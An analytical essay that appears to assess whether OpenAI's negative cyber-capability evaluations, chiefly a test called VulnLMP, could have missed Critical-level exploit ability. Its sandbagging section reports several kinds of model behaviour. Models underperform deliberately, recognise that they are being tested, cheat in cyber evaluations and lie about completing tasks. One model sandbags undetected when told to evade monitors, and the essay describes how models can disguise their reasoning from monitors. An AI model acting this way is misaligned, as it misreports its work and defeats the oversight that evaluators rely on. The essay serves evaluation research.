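In this example, a perfect verifier would raise the sensitivity only to 56%, because the search and the budget would still limit it. Raising both the search and budget figures to 95% instead would bring the sensitivity to about 81% and the final probability down to about 7%. Running the same campaign twice would help if the second run could succeed where the first had failed, but it would add almost nothing if the harness steered both runs away from the same flaw.

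Sensitivity also depends on what kind of Critical model the laboratory is trying to detect. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi accepted OpenAI's High rating and thought its assessments would have caught a very large jump in ability, but doubted that they would reliably catch a dangerous ability confined to a narrow area. VulnLMP has this weakness if its projects are mostly browsers and similar programs. A model that had improved at everything would probably have exploited one of them, but one unusually good at attacking databases might not have.

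### Harness, budget and verifier

A weak harness could explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI's tests of Astra on a browser and an operating system are some evidence against this explanation. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, with web access, common research tools and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September did not make clear how much the experts who led these tests had helped the model. According to the system card, published two days later, they could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or influence the direction of its research.

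Astra, like Mythos Preview, succeeded without a specialised harness. Sol's results on the Linux kernel suggest that a weaker model may still need one, so a better harness might have changed the outcome for some VulnLMP projects.

The model may also have run out of time or tokens. Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working browser exploit, and the experts then found that the browser they had given it lacked some of its normal defences. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure for a model that OpenAI rates Critical. Even after 30 hours, the exploit would not have met VulnLMP's requirement for standard configurations.

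VulnLMP's campaigns ran for several days, so a limit of a few hours did not cause the failures of GPT-5.5 and Sol. Those two models may still have needed much more time than Astra. The length of a campaign is also a poor measure of how many tokens a model used, because a model does no reasoning while it waits for software to compile.

A verifier can also reject a real exploit, and laboratories sometimes discover such errors only after publishing results. OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro's public grader in July but concluded by September that the grader could not identify the causes of crashes accurately enough, which limited the scores a model could reach. OpenAI then added another agent to examine each submission. For VulnLMP, the simplest safeguard is for experts to recheck the most promising leads that the verifiers rejected.

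### Refusals

The models may also have refused part of the work, as OpenAI does not say whether it weakened their refusals for VulnLMP. Outside tests offer some evidence that refusals do not explain the negative result. OpenAI gave AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal version when the launch version refused. They found only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI added for release, and still found clear limits against hardened targets.

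These tests make it unlikely that refusals alone kept GPT-5.5 or Sol below Critical, although none of them repeated VulnLMP itself.

OpenAI's biology tests show how much refusals can distort a score, and how to report them. On one set of questions about laboratory skills, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, or 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. The true ability lies between the two figures. VulnLMP has no equivalent adjustment, because counting a refused exploit as a success would make the test meaningless. OpenAI could instead publish how many campaigns contained a refusal and at what stage it occurred.

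Training a model not to refuse can also change its abilities, so testing only that version isn't enough. In September, OpenAI reported results for a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained this way. It scored 0.45 on a test of predicting whether viruses can enter cells, compared with 0.42 for ordinary Astra. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 for ordinary Astra. OpenAI used whichever version came closer to the danger threshold, a rule that would also suit a cyber test.

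### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this in GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave the model an incentive to score below 50% on one test, but it scored 99.6%. On two sets of questions, it answered everything correctly whether or not it had an incentive to fail. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's "deferred subversion" tasks.

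However, GPT-5.5 often seemed to realise that Apollo was testing it. In 52% of the samples with an incentive to score badly, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test, and sometimes named sandbagging. The figure was 0% in the samples without the incentive. A model that performs well because it has recognised the test might still deliberately underperform elsewhere. thezvi raised this problem and argued that tests of this kind are falling behind the models.

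Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result: its accuracy did not drop when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower rate could mean Sol was less aware of the tests or that its awareness was less visible. In one of the sandbagging tests, Sol completely misjudged the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test could lower its score for a reason the testers never considered.

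Both models' behaviour in other tests makes sandbagging in VulnLMP less plausible. In AISI's cyber evaluations, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 15% of samples and Sol in 12%. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Models that exaggerate their success are probably not trying to hide what they can do, although they might act differently in a test of dangerous abilities.

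Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this works only if the model doesn't disguise its reasoning. OpenAI measures this risk by asking models to change how they write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI took GPT-5.5's low rate as evidence that it would struggle to mislead a monitor. thezvi objected that the model might not care about instructions on how to reason. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of how well it could disguise its reasoning if it tried.

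The problem is more serious for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers told it to evade the monitors. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI also conceded that it probably couldn't catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already covertly sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI replies that most of its evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol.

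Sandbagging could undermine a future negative result, because a model can hide its ability to build an exploit. If Astra's successor failed a test like VulnLMP, evaluators would have to consider whether it had deliberately dropped its best leads, which would look much like the poor judgement that OpenAI described in GPT-5.5 and Sol. One check is to train a copy of the model briefly on successful exploits. A large improvement after so little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Sandbagging cannot explain Astra's Critical rating, because a model cannot fake an exploit that a sound verifier confirms.

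### Checking that the test can detect success

The most direct way to measure a test's sensitivity is to run it on a positive control, a case where the testers know the ability is present. A medical laboratory, for example, runs its test on a sample known to contain the virus, and distrusts negative results if the test misses it. For VulnLMP, the positive control would be a model, or a team of human experts, known to be able to build critical-severity exploits for hardened software.

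OpenAI has published VulnLMP results for only two models, and both failed, so outsiders have no evidence that any model could pass. Astra would have been an obvious control. If OpenAI had run it with the same projects, harness and budget as Sol, a success would have greatly strengthened the July result, and a failure would have shown that a Critical model could fail the test. Instead, OpenAI retired VulnLMP. It said that two of its older cyber tests had become saturated, but did not give this as the reason for retiring VulnLMP.

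Before a Critical model exists, a laboratory can still use known flaws to check parts of the test. For Lantern, the invented picture viewer, testers could put back a repaired flaw for which an expert had written a working exploit. Giving the model no hints would test its search for the flaw. Giving it the flaw's location would test whether it could finish within the budget, and submitting the expert's exploit would test the verifier. If the verifier accepted 18 of 20 such exploits, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate would be about 68% to 99%, so a precise estimate would need more than 20 exploits.

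Known flaws are imperfect controls because the model may remember them, and because they may be easier than the flaws that remain undiscovered. Both biases would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

OpenAI's newer tests have something close to a positive control. Sandbox Bench consists of 22 challenges based on programs that run other code, read files or control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, so the test separates a model that OpenAI rates Critical from one it rates High. But the programs are only a first layer of defence in the systems that inspired them, and the comparison includes only one Critical model.

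Plotting results against computation can reveal that a test stopped too early, and it also prevents misleading comparisons. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a maximum of 30.3%, while GPT-6 Sol, a newer model released in September, reached 22.1%. However, GPT-6 Sol did better at comparable numbers of output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher score by using far more. If GPT-6 Sol could have continued to improve with a larger budget, its maximum score understates its ability.

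Near misses help estimate how far a model is from success. Suppose an exploit needs five steps and the model completes each one 60% of the time. It will complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If a modest improvement raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will complete all five about 33% of the time, and at 90% it will do so about 59% of the time. A test that reports only finished exploits would show a sudden jump even though the underlying skills had improved steadily.

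Testers can investigate a near miss by supplying the missing piece. If a model can read Lantern's memory but not change it, an expert could supply a way to change it and see whether the model completes the attack. If it does, the model was one step away from a working exploit. Sol's near miss was a warning, because the model had turned a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash into a controlled primitive. OpenAI treated this as a sign of greater efficiency but did not estimate how far Sol still was from a working exploit.

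Outside replication can catch mistakes that the laboratory cannot see in its own test. Outside tests can also miss an ability, so two negative results are much stronger evidence than one only if the tests have different weaknesses. The most useful replication would let outsiders choose new projects for VulnLMP, improve its harness and set a larger budget.

### How long a rule-out lasts

A negative result applies to the model as the laboratory tested it, with the tools available at the time. After release, users may build better harnesses, and falling prices allow longer campaigns. Extra training can raise the model's ability further. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with such training, within weeks of the July test, and someone who stole an ordinary model's weights could train it similarly. If a negative result is meant to cover stolen weights, the laboratory should also test a version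 with this training.

A negative result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so a successor needs a new test. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra just 29 days after Sol's negative result.

The prior probability that a model has the capability should also rise as models improve. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a negative result lowers a 10% chance to 5%, but lowers a 60% chance only to 43%. A test good enough for a model well below the threshold may therefore be too weak for one close to it. Once Astra had shown strong early results, a single failure in VulnLMP could not have justified the confidence OpenAI placed in the same result for GPT-5.5.

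A laboratory could state in advance when it would stop relying on a negative result. It might commit to retesting the model after any further training in security work, or whenever a new harness raised the model's score on a benchmark of known flaws by a set amount. A fixed expiry date would be simpler and would cover improvements that nobody had thought to monitor.

### Whether the result covers other models

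OpenAI has also applied its negative results to models it did not test in the same way. It generally treated GPT-5.5's results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the setting with more parallel computation, and ran separate tests where it thought the difference could matter. In its account of VulnLMP, OpenAI mentions only GPT-5.5. Pro's extra parallel computation could matter a great deal in a search for flaws, but its advantage was probably small in this case because VulnLMP already runs many investigations at once.

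The main evidence for extending Sol's negative result to Terra and Luna is their lower puzzle scores. This evidence is only indirect, because VulnLMP's main bottleneck was the judgement needed to choose between leads in a long campaign, which puzzles test much less.

A smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one because it is cheaper to run. Suppose a large model has a 0.5% chance of producing an exploit on each attempt, and a small one has a 0.2% chance at a fifth of the cost. An attacker can make 500 attempts with the small model for the price of 100 with the large one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with the small model and 39% with the large one. A laboratory can account for this by testing both models on the same budget.

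OpenAI made another comparison in September, when it rated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna below Critical. By then it had retired VulnLMP, and it relied on automated tests. On 20 recent V8 flaws, Astra's maximum success rate was 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol's was 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna succeeded on none. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded on ten challenges and the two newer models on one each. Because Astra is known to be Critical, scoring far below it is better evidence for the lower rating than a low score alone.

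OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-6 Sol showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. This part of the argument depends on the July finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, which rested largely on VulnLMP. If VulnLMP missed something in GPT-5.6 Sol, the mistake could also affect the ratings of Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
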